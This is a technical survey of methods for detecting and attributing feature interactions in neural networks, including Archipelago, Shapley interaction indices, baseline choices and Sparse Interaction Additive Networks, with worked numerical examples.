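Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does This Interaction Affect Me?*, objected to using one number both to detect an interaction and to describe its effect. For example, a model might give a film review a sentiment score of 0 without the words "awful" and "horrible", −3 with either one and −4 with both. The four-point difference is $-4 + 3 + 3 + 0 = +2$, because the second word lowers the score by less than it would alone. Someone who reads +2 as the effect of the two words would think they make the review more favourable.

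Their method, Archipelago, therefore has two formulas. ArchAttribute measures the joint effect of a set $I$ by giving its features their actual values $x^*$ while all other features stay at the baseline:

$$\phi(I) = f\left(x^*_I + x'_{\setminus I}\right) - f(x').$$

In the film review, this is −4. ArchDetect decides which features interact, using the squared four-point difference

$$\omega_{ij}(x) = \left(\frac{f(x^*_{\{i,j\}} + x_{\setminus\{i,j\}}) - f(x'_{\{i\}} + x^*_{\{j\}} + x_{\setminus\{i,j\}}) - f(x^*_{\{i\}} + x'_{\{j\}} + x_{\setminus\{i,j\}}) + f(x'_{\{i,j\}} + x_{\setminus\{i,j\}})}{h_i h_j}\right)^2,$$

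where $h_i = |x^*_i - x'_i|$ and $x_{\setminus\{i,j\}}$ contains the values of the other features. ArchDetect calculates this twice, with the other features at their actual values and at the baseline, and takes the average:

$$\bar\omega_{ij} = \tfrac12\left(\omega_{ij}(x^*) + \omega_{ij}(x')\right).$$

For our function at $(1,1,1,1)$ with a zero baseline, the four-point difference for $\{1,2\}$ is $2 - 1 - 1 + 1 = 1$ when $x_3$ and $x_4$ are 1, and $1 - 0 - 0 + 0 = 1$ when they are 0, so the ArchDetect score is 1. For $\{1,3\}$, both differences are zero. ArchAttribute gives $\{1,2\}$ the value $f(1,1,0,0) - f(0,0,0,0) = 1$ and $\{3,4\}$ the same value, and these add up to the full output of 2.

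ArchDetect then merges pairs that share a feature, so each feature belongs to exactly one group. This recovers larger interactions without testing each of them, but it puts all three features of $x_1x_2 + x_2x_3$ in one group.

Checking only two settings of the other features keeps the number of model evaluations proportional to the square of the number of features, but it can miss conditions that mix actual and baseline values. Suppose a model's output changes only when $x_1$ and $x_2$ have their actual values and $x_3$ and $x_4$ have their baseline values. ArchDetect finds $\{1,2\}$ and $\{3,4\}$ but no link between them, so it reports two pairwise interactions instead of one four-way interaction. Tsang and colleagues assume that such mixtures are unlikely because a baseline is supposed to carry no information.

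They tested detection on four functions of 40 features, with all actual values at 1 and all baseline values at −1. Three of the functions contain conditions that require as many as 20 features to have particular values at once. ArchDetect ranked every pair correctly on all four functions, for an AUC of 1.0. On the three functions with these conditions, the other methods, including NID and two Shapley indices, had AUCs between 0.50 and 0.78.

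The reason is that two features can change whether a condition on 20 features is met only if the other 18 already match. Setting each of those 18 randomly to its actual or baseline value produces a full match about once in 262,000 trials. ArchDetect tests the matching case directly. But Tsang and colleagues designed the functions around the two settings that ArchDetect checks, so the result does not show how often such conditions occur in real networks.

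For the joint effects, they compared each method's scores with human judgements of phrases in film reviews, using the language model BERT as the classifier. Among the highest and lowest 10% of scores, the correlation with human judgements was 0.84 for ArchAttribute, 0.74 for Integrated Gradients, 0.29 for a pairwise Shapley-Taylor index and 0.13 for Integrated Hessians. In a similar test on images, the AUC was 0.92 for ArchAttribute and 0.79 for Integrated Gradients.

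These results support the distinction between detection and attribution, but they are weak evidence of which method describes the network best. Humans labelled the sentiment of whole phrases, which is what ArchAttribute estimates, while the interaction indices measure how far a phrase's sentiment differs from the sum of its words' sentiments. A method could also score well by matching human intuition even where the network behaves differently.

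### Shapley values and their interaction indices

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide the proceeds of a joint project among its participants. Here the features are the participants, and $v(S)$ is the change in the model's output when only the features in $S$ have their actual values and the rest stay at the baseline. For $p$ features, Kim and Lee (2026), in *TT-FSI*, define the Shapley value of feature $i$ as

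$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq \{1,\dots,p\} \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(p-|S|-1)!}{p!}\left[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\right].$$

This is the average change from adding feature $i$ if one switches the features from baseline to actual values in a random order.

For $x_1x_2 + x_3x_4$, with every feature equal to 1 and a zero baseline, adding $x_1$ raises the output by 1 if $x_2$ is already present and by 0 otherwise. Since $x_2$ comes before $x_1$ in half of all orders, the Shapley value of $x_1$ is 0.5, and by symmetry the other three features also get 0.5. In $x_1x_3 + x_2x_4$, $x_1$ is paired with $x_3$ instead, but every feature still gets 0.5. The values divide the output of 2 fairly, but they don't show which features interact.

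An interaction index gives values to sets of features as well. The simplest starting point is the Möbius coefficient

$$a(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, v(T),$$

which for a pair is the four-point difference with all other features at the baseline. In our example, $a(\{1,2\})$ and $a(\{3,4\})$ are 1 and all other coefficients are zero. Each feature's Shapley value is the sum of all coefficients that involve it, each divided by the size of its set, which gives 0.5 again.

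There are as many coefficients as sets, so most indices report only sets up to some order $\ell$, often 2, and must account for larger interactions within those sets. The Shapley-Taylor index leaves the coefficients below order $\ell$ unchanged and divides the coefficient of each set larger than $\ell$ equally among that set's subsets of size $\ell$.

Faith-Shap instead treats the values as a simple model of the output. For a set $T$ of present features, the prediction $\hat v(T)$ is the sum of the values of all subsets of $T$ with at most $\ell$ features. The Faith-Shap values are those that minimise the weighted squared error

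$$\sum_{T} w(T)\,\bigl[\hat v(T) - v(T)\bigr]^2,$$

with weights $w(T)$ of the kind that produce Shapley values, and an exact fit when all features are present.

At order 2, both indices give 1 to each true pair in our example and 0 to everything else. They differ only when the model contains interactions above the chosen order. For $x_1x_2x_3$ at $(1,1,1)$ with a zero baseline, the results at order 2 are:

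| | Shapley-Taylor | Faith-Shap |
|---|---|---|
| Each single feature | 0 | −1/6 |
| Each pair | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Predicted output, one feature present (true value 0) | 0 | −1/6 |
| Predicted output, two features present (true value 0) | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Predicted output, all three present (true value 1) | 1 | 1 |

Faith-Shap approximates the model with half the total squared error of Shapley-Taylor, but it gives a negative effect to features that do nothing on their own. Shapley-Taylor correctly gives these features no individual effect. Kim and Lee recommend Faith-Shap where an explanation has to match the model closely. Shapley-Taylor would be better for someone who wants to know what a feature does alone. If the model has no interactions above order $\ell$, as in some restricted networks, both methods give the same result.

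### The choice of baseline

All of these methods except NID need a baseline, and it can change the answer completely. The table shows their results for $x_1x_2 + x_3x_4$ at $(1,1,1,1)$ with baselines of all zeros and all −1:

| Measure | {1,2}, baseline 0 | {1,2}, baseline −1 | {1,3}, baseline 0 | {1,3}, baseline −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Hessians | 0.25 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| ArchDetect | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
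| ArchAttribute | 1 | 0 | 0 | −4 |
| Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap, order 2 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

With the second baseline, ArchAttribute gives $\{1,2\}$ a value of 0 because the product $x_1x_2$ is already 1 when both features are −1, so moving both to 1 doesn't change it. The Shapley indices give the pair a value of 4, which offsets individual effects of −2 for each feature. All these values are correct, but ArchAttribute measures the total effect of changing both features, while the Shapley indices separate the interaction from the individual effects.

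The −4 for $\{1,3\}$ shows why one should use ArchAttribute only on sets that a detector has already found. The two features don't interact, but changing either one alone to 1 breaks up a pair of matching signs and lowers the output by 2.

The baseline does not affect ArchDetect's result in this example because the second derivative of a product is the same everywhere, but it can matter for other functions. For $\max(0, x_1 + x_2)$ at $(1,1)$, the four-point difference with a baseline of zero is $2 - 1 - 1 + 0 = 0$, since the function equals $x_1 + x_2$ at all four points. With a baseline of −1, the difference is 2. A poor choice of baseline can therefore hide an interaction. A feature also appears to have no interactions if its actual value equals its baseline value, so with an average patient as the baseline, ArchDetect would miss any interactions involving age for a patient of average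 age.

Janizek and colleagues address this by averaging over many baselines drawn from the training data. If the features in our example are independent and uniform between −1 and 1, the average for $\{1,2\}$ is 0.25 for Integrated Hessians and 1 for ArchAttribute, the same as with a zero baseline. If the features run from 0 to 1 instead, the average is 0.75 for ArchAttribute and 0.25 for the four-point difference, which equals the purified pair effect at that point. Averaging therefore removes the arbitrary choice of baseline, but makes the scores depend on the data distribution, as the plots of a GA2M do.

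*Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), concludes that no method for measuring the effects of single features is free of such assumptions. It describes an earlier comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist in which studies report their baseline and other choices. Reporting these choices makes the disagreements easier to understand, but an analyst still has to decide which question to ask.

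### Inputs that never occur

Switching features one at a time also creates combinations that may not exist in the data. If $x_2$ is an exact copy of $x_1$, the models $x_1x_2$ and $x_1^2$ agree on every input in the data, but with a zero baseline the first has a pair interaction of 1 at $(1,1)$ and the second has none. The interactions differ only because the calculation uses the points $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, which never occur in the data.

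One remedy is conditional replacement, which gives the absent features values that are plausible given the present ones. This keeps the inputs realistic but can create interactions in a model that has none. Take the additive model $x_1 + x_2$, where $x_2$ is again a copy of $x_1$ and both average zero. If only $x_1 = 1$ is known, $x_2$ must also be 1, so the expected output is 2. It is also 2 if only $x_2$ is known or if both are, and 0 if neither is. The four-point difference is $2 - 2 - 2 + 0 = -2$, so the additive model appears to have a strong negative interaction.

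The right kind of replacement depends on the purpose. An engineer debugging a model wants to know what its formula does, including in unusual cases, and should replace features independently. A scientist using a model to study data may prefer conditional replacement, but should then expect correlations to show up as interactions. Sarpong and Commey point out that the two approaches give the same results only if the features are independent.

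### The cost of testing every subset

An exact Shapley calculation requires the model's output for every subset of features, and twenty features have about a million subsets. ArchDetect and Integrated Hessians avoid this by considering only pairs. For long prompts to large language models, researchers instead search for a small number of strong interactions.

Two recent methods use tensor networks, which represent a huge table of numbers as a chain or tree of small tables. Kim and Lee use them to convert model outputs into Faith-Shap values. A standard program does this by building a matrix with one row and one column for each subset of features, which would take up almost nine terabytes for 20 features. But the weights in the Faith-Shap formula depend only on the sizes of sets, so a program can instead process the features one by one and keep two running counts. On six datasets with 8 to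 20 features, this was up to 85 times faster than the standard program. At 20 features it took less than ten seconds, while the competing methods failed.

This makes exact values practical for small problems, but the method still requires the model's output for all million subsets, and each additional feature doubles that number.

In *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks*, Heidari, Li and Rabusseau (2026) avoid enumerating feature subsets by fitting a simpler function to the model and explaining that function instead. This surrogate is multilinear, meaning it is a sum of products, with each feature (or a transformed version of it) appearing at most once in each product.

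Our example is already multilinear, so it shows the idea without any fitting. To find the Shapley value of $x_1$, set the other features to a common value $t$ and compare the outputs with $x_1$ present and absent:

$$f(1,t,t,t) - f(0,t,t,t) = (t + t^2) - t^2 = t.$$

The power of $t$ is the number of other features in each interaction with $x_1$. Here $x_1$ has one interaction, with one other feature, and dividing it equally between the two features gives 0.5. With $p$ features, the difference is a polynomial of degree at most $p-1$, so $p$ values of $t$ are enough to determine it. For a pair of features, Heidari and colleagues' method needs $4(p-1)$ evaluations of the surrogate, or 156 with 40 features.

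They report 25 to 1,000 times the speed of a sampling method with similar accuracy. The result is exact for the surrogate but not necessarily for the model. If the surrogate's output is wrong by at most $\varepsilon$ for every subset, the error is at most $2\varepsilon$ for a Shapley value and $4\varepsilon$ for a pair. Checking that condition directly would again require evaluating every subset, so in practice an analyst has to rely on a sample.

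### What kind of interaction it is

Even an exact interaction value doesn't show how the features work together. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, August 2026) proposes six labels for a feature's role. A feature is inactive if it has no relevant effect, and standalone if its effect is the same with or without the other features. Otherwise, the other features may amplify its effect, make it redundant by supplying the same effect, switch it off (gate it), or reverse its direction.

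To assign a label, Oh compares the actual input with many background rows from the data. The standalone effect is the change from giving the feature its actual value in a background row. The in-context effect is the change from doing so when all the other features have their actual values. The interaction effect is the difference between the two. Oh also uses the effect of the remaining features without this one to distinguish redundancy from gating.

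Oh's example compares the logical function OR with both inputs on and AND with one input off. If the background contains all four combinations equally often, the results for the first input, which is on in both cases, are:

| | OR at (1,1) | AND at (1,0) |
|---|---|---|
| Standalone effect | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| In-context effect | 0 | 0 |
| Interaction effect | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Effect of the remaining input | 0.25 | −0.25 |
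| Label | redundant | gated |

The interaction values are identical, but in the OR case the second input already produces the output by itself, while in the AND case it prevents the first from having any effect. The difference would matter to a loan applicant, for example, because in the AND case changing the second input could let the first affect the decision.

In tests with known functions, the taxonomy identified redundancy and gating correctly in about three quarters of cases, while interaction values alone never did. That score of zero exaggerates the difference, because guessing between the two would have been right about half the time. On eight real datasets, 45% to 57% of feature pairs with nearly identical Shapley-based scores had different labels. The labels depend on the user's choice of threshold for the smallest relevant effect.

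Oh does not claim to detect interactions better than existing methods. In a comparison on trained models, 86% to 91% of Oh's highest-ranked pairs were correct, compared with 91% to 95% for dedicated indices. Applying the same labels to Shapley interaction values worked about equally well, so analysts could add the taxonomy to the tools they already use.

The labels also do not show which features interact with each other. In $x_1x_2 + x_3x_4$ at $(1,1,1,1)$, with background values spread evenly between −1 and 1, every feature has a standalone effect of 0 and an in-context effect of 1. All four are labelled "amplified", and they would get the same label in $x_1x_3 + x_2x_4$, where the pairs are different. To find the pairs, Oh ranks the features by the size of their interaction effects and tests only pairs among the top 12, so there are at most 66 to test however many features the model has.

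## Sparse Interaction Additive Networks: detect first, then restrict

In *Sparse Interaction Additive Networks via Feature Interaction Detection and Sparse Selection* (2022), Enouen and Liu use the interactions found in an unrestricted network to decide which interactions to allow in a restricted one. They first train an ordinary network on all the features and search it for interactions with Archipelago, which compares the network's outputs as features switch between actual and baseline values. They then train an additive network, called a SIAN, with one small subnetwork for each feature or group of features that the search selected. The SIAN learns from the original data and uses only the list of groups from the first network.

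The groups can have three or more features, and groups of that size make a search essential. Thirty features form 4,060 triples and 142,506 groups of five, far too many to give each group its own subnetwork.

### Selecting the groups

The analyst sets a maximum order $K$, a strength threshold $\theta$ and a heredity threshold $\tau$. The search then runs as follows:

1. Make every single feature a candidate.
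2. Score each candidate on every point of the validation data and average the scores.
3. Select the candidates whose average score exceeds $\theta$.
4. For every set with one more feature, calculate the share of its parts that are already on the list.
5. Make the sets whose share exceeds $\tau$ the new candidates and return to step 2. Stop after scoring the sets of $K$ features.

The parts in step 4 are the sets left after removing one feature, so the share for a set $J$ is

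$$\nu(J) = \frac{1}{|J|}\,\bigl|\{\, i \in J : J \setminus \{i\} \text{ is on the list} \,\}\bigr|.$$

Enouen and Liu use $\tau = 0.5$ throughout. Suppose the search has selected the pairs $\{1,2\}$ and $\{1,3\}$ but not $\{2,3\}$. The triple $\{1,2,3\}$ then has a share of $2/3$ and becomes a candidate. If only $\{1,2\}$ had been selected, the share would be $1/3$ and the search would never score the triple. The share must be higher than one half, so a pair needs both of its features and a set of four needs at least three of its four triples. The search then scores each candidate and selects it only if the score exceeds $\theta$.

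Scoring takes the most computation. Archipelago compares four outputs for a pair of features. The extension to higher orders compares eight for a triple and 32 for a set of five. It does this in each of Archipelago's two settings of the other features, so a set of five takes 64 model evaluations for every validation point.

Suppose the first network has perfectly learned the earlier function $x_1x_2 + x_3x_4$, with features between −1 and 1 and a baseline of zero. When the other features have their actual values, switching $x_1$ on changes the output by $x_1x_2$. Dividing by the distance $x_1$ and squaring gives $x_2^2$, which averages $1/3$. When the other features are at zero, the output does not change. The score for $x_1$ is the average of these two cases, $1/6$, and the other features get the same score. With $\theta = 0.1$, all four features pass, so all six pairs are candidates. The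 pairs $\{1,2\}$ and $\{3,4\}$ score 1 and the others score 0. Every triple contains only one selected pair, so the search ends, and the second network has four subnetworks for single features and two for pairs.

SIAN succeeds where GAMI-Net's heredity rule failed because its score also counts effects that a feature has only through its interactions. But using the same threshold at every order can still make the search miss strong interactions. With $\theta = 0.2$, all four features would fail, and the search would never reach the two pairs that score 1. For $x_1x_2x_3$, each feature scores $1/18$, each pair $1/6$ and the triple 1, so the threshold has to be very low for the search to reach the triple. The scores also depend on the scale of the features. If they have unit variance, the features and pairs of $x_1x_2x_3$ all score $1/2$. Enouen and Liu choose $\theta$ from a few values using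 validation data, which should prevent the worst failures.

In theory, all three pairs inside a true triple interact, so the heredity rule could require all of them. The looser rule can still include a triple when one pair's measured score happens to fall below $\theta$. The triple's subnetwork can also learn the missing pair's effect, although that effect would not appear in the pair heatmaps.

### One large network instead of many small ones

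Additive networks usually run their subnetworks one after another, which leaves most of a graphics processor idle. SIAN can instead combine them into one large network, where each weight matrix has a block of weights for every subnetwork and zeros everywhere else. The zeros keep the subnetworks separate, so the model stays additive, and the processor can compute them all at once. Combining them this way requires every subnetwork to have the same number of layers.

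On Bike Sharing, 13 features and all their pairs give 91 subnetworks, each with hidden layers of 16, 12 and 8 units. The matrix between the first two hidden layers has about 1.6 million entries, of which only one in 91 can be nonzero. Even with the time spent multiplying by all these zeros, training time fell from 160 minutes to 5.4, compared with 61 minutes for NODE-GAM with pairs. On California Housing, it fell from 89 minutes to 6.1. The Bike Sharing model takes up 9.7 MB with the zeros stored, and 0.6 MB in SIAN's compressed format.

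These models contained every possible pair, so the times leave out the cost of training the first network and scoring its interactions.

### Results on seven datasets

Enouen and Liu trained SIANs of maximum order 1, 2, 3 and 5 and compared them with seven other kinds of model. The first five rows give mean squared errors, where lower is better, and the last two give AUCs. "Unrestricted" is an ordinary network with hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units.

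| Dataset | SIAN-1 | SIAN-2 | SIAN-3 | SIAN-5 | Unrestricted | NODE-GAM with pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appliances Energy | 0.718 | 0.763 | 0.808 | 0.801 | 0.945 | 1.064 |
| Bike Sharing | 0.387 | 0.127 | 0.125 | 0.149 | 0.374 | 0.111 |
| California Housing | 0.378 | 0.302 | 0.278 | 0.272 | 0.283 | 0.222 |
| Wine Quality | 0.551 | 0.497 | 0.497 | 0.484 | 0.495 | 0.521 |
| Song Year | 0.860 | 0.842 | 0.831 | 0.821 | 0.791 | 0.806 |
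| Higgs Boson (AUC) | 0.771 | 0.795 | 0.798 | 0.802 | 0.823 | 0.811 |
| MIMIC-III, deaths (AUC) | 0.848 | 0.855 | 0.856 | 0.856 | 0.844 | 0.826 |

SIAN had the best average rank, 3.00 out of 8, ahead of NODE-GAM at 3.71 and the unrestricted network at 3.86. That uses SIAN's best order on each dataset, but with order 5 on all of them its average would still be the best, at about 3.3. However, SIAN came first on only two of the seven datasets, and its code page, *Sparse Interaction Additive Networks (SIAN)*, says it is not state of the art on many of them. Its advantage is that it does reasonably well on very different kinds of data if someone tunes the order.

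On the Bike Sharing dataset, allowing pairwise interactions cut the error from 0.387 to 0.127, and allowing three-way interactions added almost nothing. Most of the useful interaction comes from one pair, the hour and whether it is a working day. A heatmap of that pair explains more than half the variance, with peaks at 8 a.m. and 5 p.m. on working days and steady demand through the afternoon on other days. Adding a curve for temperature raises this to 84%.

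The unrestricted network's error of 0.374 is much harder to believe. Neural Interaction Transparency reported errors of about 0.05 for ordinary networks on this dataset, and Guo and colleagues reported 0.071. The features and test data were not identical, but a gap this large suggests that the network here was poorly trained. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that restricting interactions improves accuracy. It is better evidence for the detection step, because interactions detected from a network that predicted badly were still good enough to build a model with a third of its error.

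On Appliances Energy, unlike on Bike Sharing, single features did best, and adding pairs and triples increased the error. Enouen and Liu suggest that many of the trends in this dataset involve only one feature. That alone doesn't explain the increase, because the extra subnetworks could have learned to output zero. Instead, they fit patterns in the training data that did not carry over to the test data. The dataset may still contain real interactions that the model could not learn reliably, because 19,735 rows are too few or because the training data differ too much from the test data.

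Enouen and Liu explain theoretically why this risk grows with the order of the interaction. Estimating a function of $n$ features by dividing each into $r$ ranges takes a number of data points proportional to $r^n$, and more if the data are noisy. With ten ranges per feature, 20,000 rows give an average of 200 per combination of ranges for a pair of features, 20 for a triple and 0.2 for a group of five. Below some amount of data, estimating even a real interaction does more harm than leaving it out.

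Higgs has 11 million rows, so this is much less of a problem. SIAN's AUC rose with every increase in its order, but only to 0.802, compared with 0.823 for the unrestricted network. Enouen and Liu conclude that the data contain important interactions among more than five features. NODE-GAM's result casts doubt on this, because it reached 0.811 with no interactions above pairs. Nearly half of SIAN's shortfall must therefore have another cause, such as its small subnetworks or pairs that the search left out. So must half the gap on Song Year, the other dataset where the unrestricted network did better.

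SIAN's main problem on California Housing seems to be the shape of its functions, which produce very smooth maps of house prices, while real prices can change from one block to the next. When Enouen and Liu gave the triples from their search to a version of NODE-GAM, whose trees can model sudden jumps, its error fell from 0.222 to 0.175. The search had evidently found useful triples that SIAN's own subnetworks could not fully use. On Wine Quality, the same change lowered the error only from 0.521 to 0.496.

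One of the housing triples combines latitude, longitude and the population of a census block. A large population is associated with higher prices in Los Angeles and San Francisco but not on the rural north coast. Showing this takes several maps, each for a different population size. In their 2026 survey, Enouen and Liu accept that models become harder to interpret as they include higher-order interactions. The maps still have an advantage over post-hoc scores, because they show what the model predicts everywhere in the state. When Enouen and Liu plotted Archipelago's scores for the same features, they got a noisy scatter of points with no values between them.

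For MIMIC-III, the search reduced the 465 possible functions of one or two features to 45, which fit on a few pages. Single-feature functions were enough to match the unrestricted network. One curve repeats the asthma problem from the pneumonia data. It shows the risk of death rising as a patient's score on the Glasgow Coma Scale goes from 13 to 14 or 15, where 15 means fully alert. Enouen and Liu suspect that patients with scores below 15 receive special care. Detecting interactions does not prevent this kind of error, because it occurs in a single-feature curve.

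### Errors from the first network

If the first network misses an interaction, the second network cannot learn it unless a larger group contains it. *Rational ANOVA Networks* (2026) includes a small test of how much a missing interaction can increase the error. The true function is the sum of four sine curves, one per feature, and a multiple of $x_1x_2$. A model without pairs had a mean squared error of 0.245. Adding one pair, which the method chose by looking for features with strongly linked gradients, reduced the error to 0.0015. Adding two randomly chosen pairs instead reduced it only to 0.082.

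A falsely detected interaction usually does less damage. The second network trains on the real data, so it can learn a nearly flat function for a false pair, and the reader then has one extra plot to look at. This is less reliable when features are correlated. If two features are nearly identical, a function of both can fit the data as well as the true single-feature effect, so the second network may keep the false interaction. Many false groups also make overfitting more likely, as on Appliances Energy.

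*META-ANOVA* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2024) also screens the interactions of an unrestricted model and then builds an additive one, but it fits the additive model to the unrestricted model's predictions. The additive model therefore describes the unrestricted model better, including its mistakes. SIAN's second network takes only the choice of feature groups from the first, so it can correct the first network's wrong predictions.

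Meta-ANOVA also uses a different screening rule, which takes the derivative of the model with respect to all the features in a set and measures how much it varies as the other features change. If it doesn't vary, no larger interaction contains the set, so the search can discard every larger set that does. In $x_1x_2 + x_3x_4$, the derivative for $\{1,2\}$ is always 1, which rules out every triple containing that pair. The derivative for $x_1$ is $x_2$, which varies, so $x_1$ must interact with something, but the rule can't be used to tell which feature. The same is true of the other three features, so all six pairs pass the screening, and removing the four false ones takes a further step.

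Choi and colleagues prove that their screening finds the right interactions as the data grows, provided that the first model's worst error over all possible inputs shrinks to zero. This condition is demanding because a network can have a small average error and still be badly wrong in a region with little data. The guarantee is also weaker for interactions among more features. If the squared worst error shrinks in proportion to $\psi$, their bound on the squared error of a derivative in $k$ features shrinks only as $\psi^{1/2^k}$. When $\psi$ falls by a factor of 10,000, the bound falls by a factor of 100 for one feature, 10 for a pair and about 3 for a triple.

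A small error that changes quickly can have a large effect on a derivative. Suppose a network adds $0.01\sin(30x_1)\sin(30x_2)$ to the true function. No prediction is off by more than 0.01, but the mixed derivative of the error reaches 9, compared with 1 for the product $x_1x_2$. SIAN is less sensitive to such errors because it compares points that are further apart. The four-point difference of this error is at most 0.04, although dividing by the distances can still inflate it when a feature's actual value is close to its baseline.

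### What the recovery theorem assumes

Enouen and Liu prove in the appendix to the 2022 paper that their search recovers the true interactions, but under assumptions that remove the first network from the problem. Each feature is −1 or 1, independently and with equal probability, and the search has access to exact values of the true function. Any function of such features is a sum of products,

$$f(x) = \sum_{I} c_I \prod_{i \in I} x_i,$$

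and the theorem is meant for cases where only a few of the coefficients $c_I$ differ from zero. The score of a set $A$, averaged over all pairs of random points, is then

$$\sum_{I \supseteq A} c_I^2,$$

the sum of the squared coefficients of every product that contains $A$.

A set therefore never scores higher than any of its parts, so every pair and feature in a strong triple is at least as strong as the triple itself. This is why heredity does not exclude any strong sets in the theorem. In the experiments, Enouen and Liu use the score that is faster to compute, with only two settings of the other features. That score lacks this property, as the example of $x_1x_2x_3$ with features between −1 and 1 shows.

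The search returns every true interaction together with all of its nonempty subsets. For $x_1x_2x_3$, it returns seven sets, although only the triple has a nonzero coefficient. The model can still fit the data with the six extra functions, but a selected group isn't necessarily a separate effect. The theorem also doesn't cover noise, correlated features or a first network that has learned the wrong function.

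### Uses up to 2026

*Higher-Order Causal Structure Learning with Additive Models* (2025) later applied SIANs to causal research, using them as the main part of a model for learning which variables influence each other and which do so jointly. Missing an interaction matters more here than in prediction, because the goal is to recover the structure itself.

Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, ran the whole procedure on two small medical datasets. The SIAN was 72.7% accurate on Diabetes and 83.6% on Heart Disease, compared with 75.3% and 86.9% for the unrestricted network. The test sets have only 154 and 61 cases, so the differences amount to four and two patients. The interactions joined the features into separate groups of at most four, small enough to make exact explanations of the model's predictions practical.

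Other researchers have tried to do without the first network. *SCAN* (2026) builds an additive model from components of the form

$$h\Bigl(\sum_j \alpha_j B_j(x_j)\Bigr),$$

where each $B_j$ is a learned function of one feature and $h$ is an S-shaped curve that makes the features interact. Training sets most of the weights $\alpha_j$ to zero, so each component ends up with a few features. As with the penalty in Neural Interaction Transparency, selection and fitting happen in the same training run. There is no list of candidates, no maximum order and no heredity rule that could exclude a strong interaction because its parts look weak. Unlike a SIAN, however, such a model gives the analyst no list of groups to check or correct before the final model trains.

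## What a restricted network lets one explain exactly

Restricting feature interactions makes a whole network easier to understand, but a patient or a loan applicant usually wants an explanation of one prediction. For an ordinary network, an exact explanation can require checking every subset of the features. Limiting the interactions can reduce the checks to a manageable number, although this depends on what the explanation has to prove.

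### Shapley values that match the model's terms

Shapley values divide a prediction among individual features, so they normally hide which features interact. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, extend them to sets of features. Their $n$-Shapley values give a number to every set of at most $n$ features, and these numbers add up to the prediction minus the average prediction. For $n = 1$ they are the ordinary Shapley values $\phi_i$. For $n = 2$ they are

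$$\Phi_{ij} = \Delta_{ij}, \qquad \Phi_i = \phi_i - \tfrac12 \sum_{j \neq i} \Delta_{ij}.$$

Here $\Delta_{ij}$ is the four-point difference for features $i$ and $j$, averaged over the sets of other features that may be present. An ordinary Shapley value includes half of each pairwise interaction, and the formula for $\Phi_i$ removes these halves.

If a model has no interactions above order $n$, its $n$-Shapley values are the terms of an additive model that makes the same predictions. Take $x_1x_2 + x_3x_4$, with independent features that average zero, and let absent features take random values from the data. The expected output is zero if only $x_1$ or only $x_2$ is present, and $x_1x_2$ if both are. The four-point difference for $\{1,2\}$ is therefore $x_1x_2 - 0 - 0 + 0$, and it stays the same when $x_3$, $x_4$ or both are present, so $\Phi_{12} = x_1x_2$. Likewise, $\Phi_{34} = x_3x_4$,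 and the other four pairs get zero. The ordinary Shapley value of $x_1$ is $\tfrac12 x_1x_2$, so $\Phi_1 = \tfrac12 x_1x_2 - \tfrac12 x_1x_2 = 0$, and the other single features also get zero. The nonzero 2-Shapley values are therefore the two terms of the function.

The $n$-Shapley values depend only on the function and the data, unlike the unpurified plots of an additive network. When the features are independent, these values equal the purified terms.

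The theorem holds for any data if the absent features take values independently of the present ones. With conditional replacement, the features themselves must be independent, because correlations can otherwise show up as interactions. Bordt and von Luxburg calculate the size of this effect for the additive model $x_1 + x_2$, where both features are normally distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation $\rho$. Conditional replacement gives this model a pair term, $-\rho(x_1 + x_2)$, and the first Shapley value becomes

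$$\phi_1 = \left(1 + \tfrac{\rho}{2}\right)x_1 - \tfrac{\rho}{2}\,x_2.$$

With $\rho = 0.8$, $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$, the Shapley values of $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 1.4 and −0.4, although $x_2$ has its average value and adds nothing to the sum. If missing features are instead replaced independently of the known ones, the Shapley values are 1 and 0.

If the model has interactions among more than $n$ features, the values absorb shares of those interactions, and these shares can cancel. In $x_1x_2 + x_1x_3$ at the point $(1, 1, -1)$, again with features that average zero, $x_1$ gets a share of $\tfrac12$ from the first interaction and $-\tfrac12$ from the second, so its Shapley value is zero even though it takes part in both.

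Knowing the highest interaction order in advance also saves computation. The term for a pair depends only on the expected outputs for the pair, each of its features and the empty set. Explaining a model with 40 features and no interactions above pairs therefore takes 821 expected outputs instead of more than a trillion. An ordinary network may also have no larger interactions, but an analyst who doesn't know this can't safely skip the larger sets.

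Each expected output is an average over data, which limits which interactions one can estimate precisely. Bordt and von Luxburg tested this on checkerboard functions, each of which contains a single interaction of a chosen order. They could estimate an interaction among three features precisely. They could reliably detect an interaction among seven features but not measure it precisely, even with up to a million samples per expected output. Using too few samples also produced false interactions of lower order.

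### Networks designed for cheap Shapley values

Some architectures provide Shapley values with little extra computation. In *HarsanyiNet* (2023), different hidden units represent different Harsanyi interactions, another name for the Möbius coefficients of sets of features, and connect directly to the output. After one forward pass, one can divide each unit's contribution equally among its features and add up each feature's shares. This gives exact Shapley values for this network, but doesn't explain a different network that is already trained.

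The tree-like pairwise network of Richman and colleagues sums functions of feature pairs and passes the result through an output function $g$. They point to earlier proofs that a model with only pairwise interactions allows a shortcut for computing each feature's contribution. One switches the features from baseline to actual values one at a time, in any order, and records how much each switch changes the output. One then starts again from the baseline with the order reversed, and averages the two changes for each feature.

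| Order of switching in $x_1x_2 + x_3x_4$ | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | $x_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

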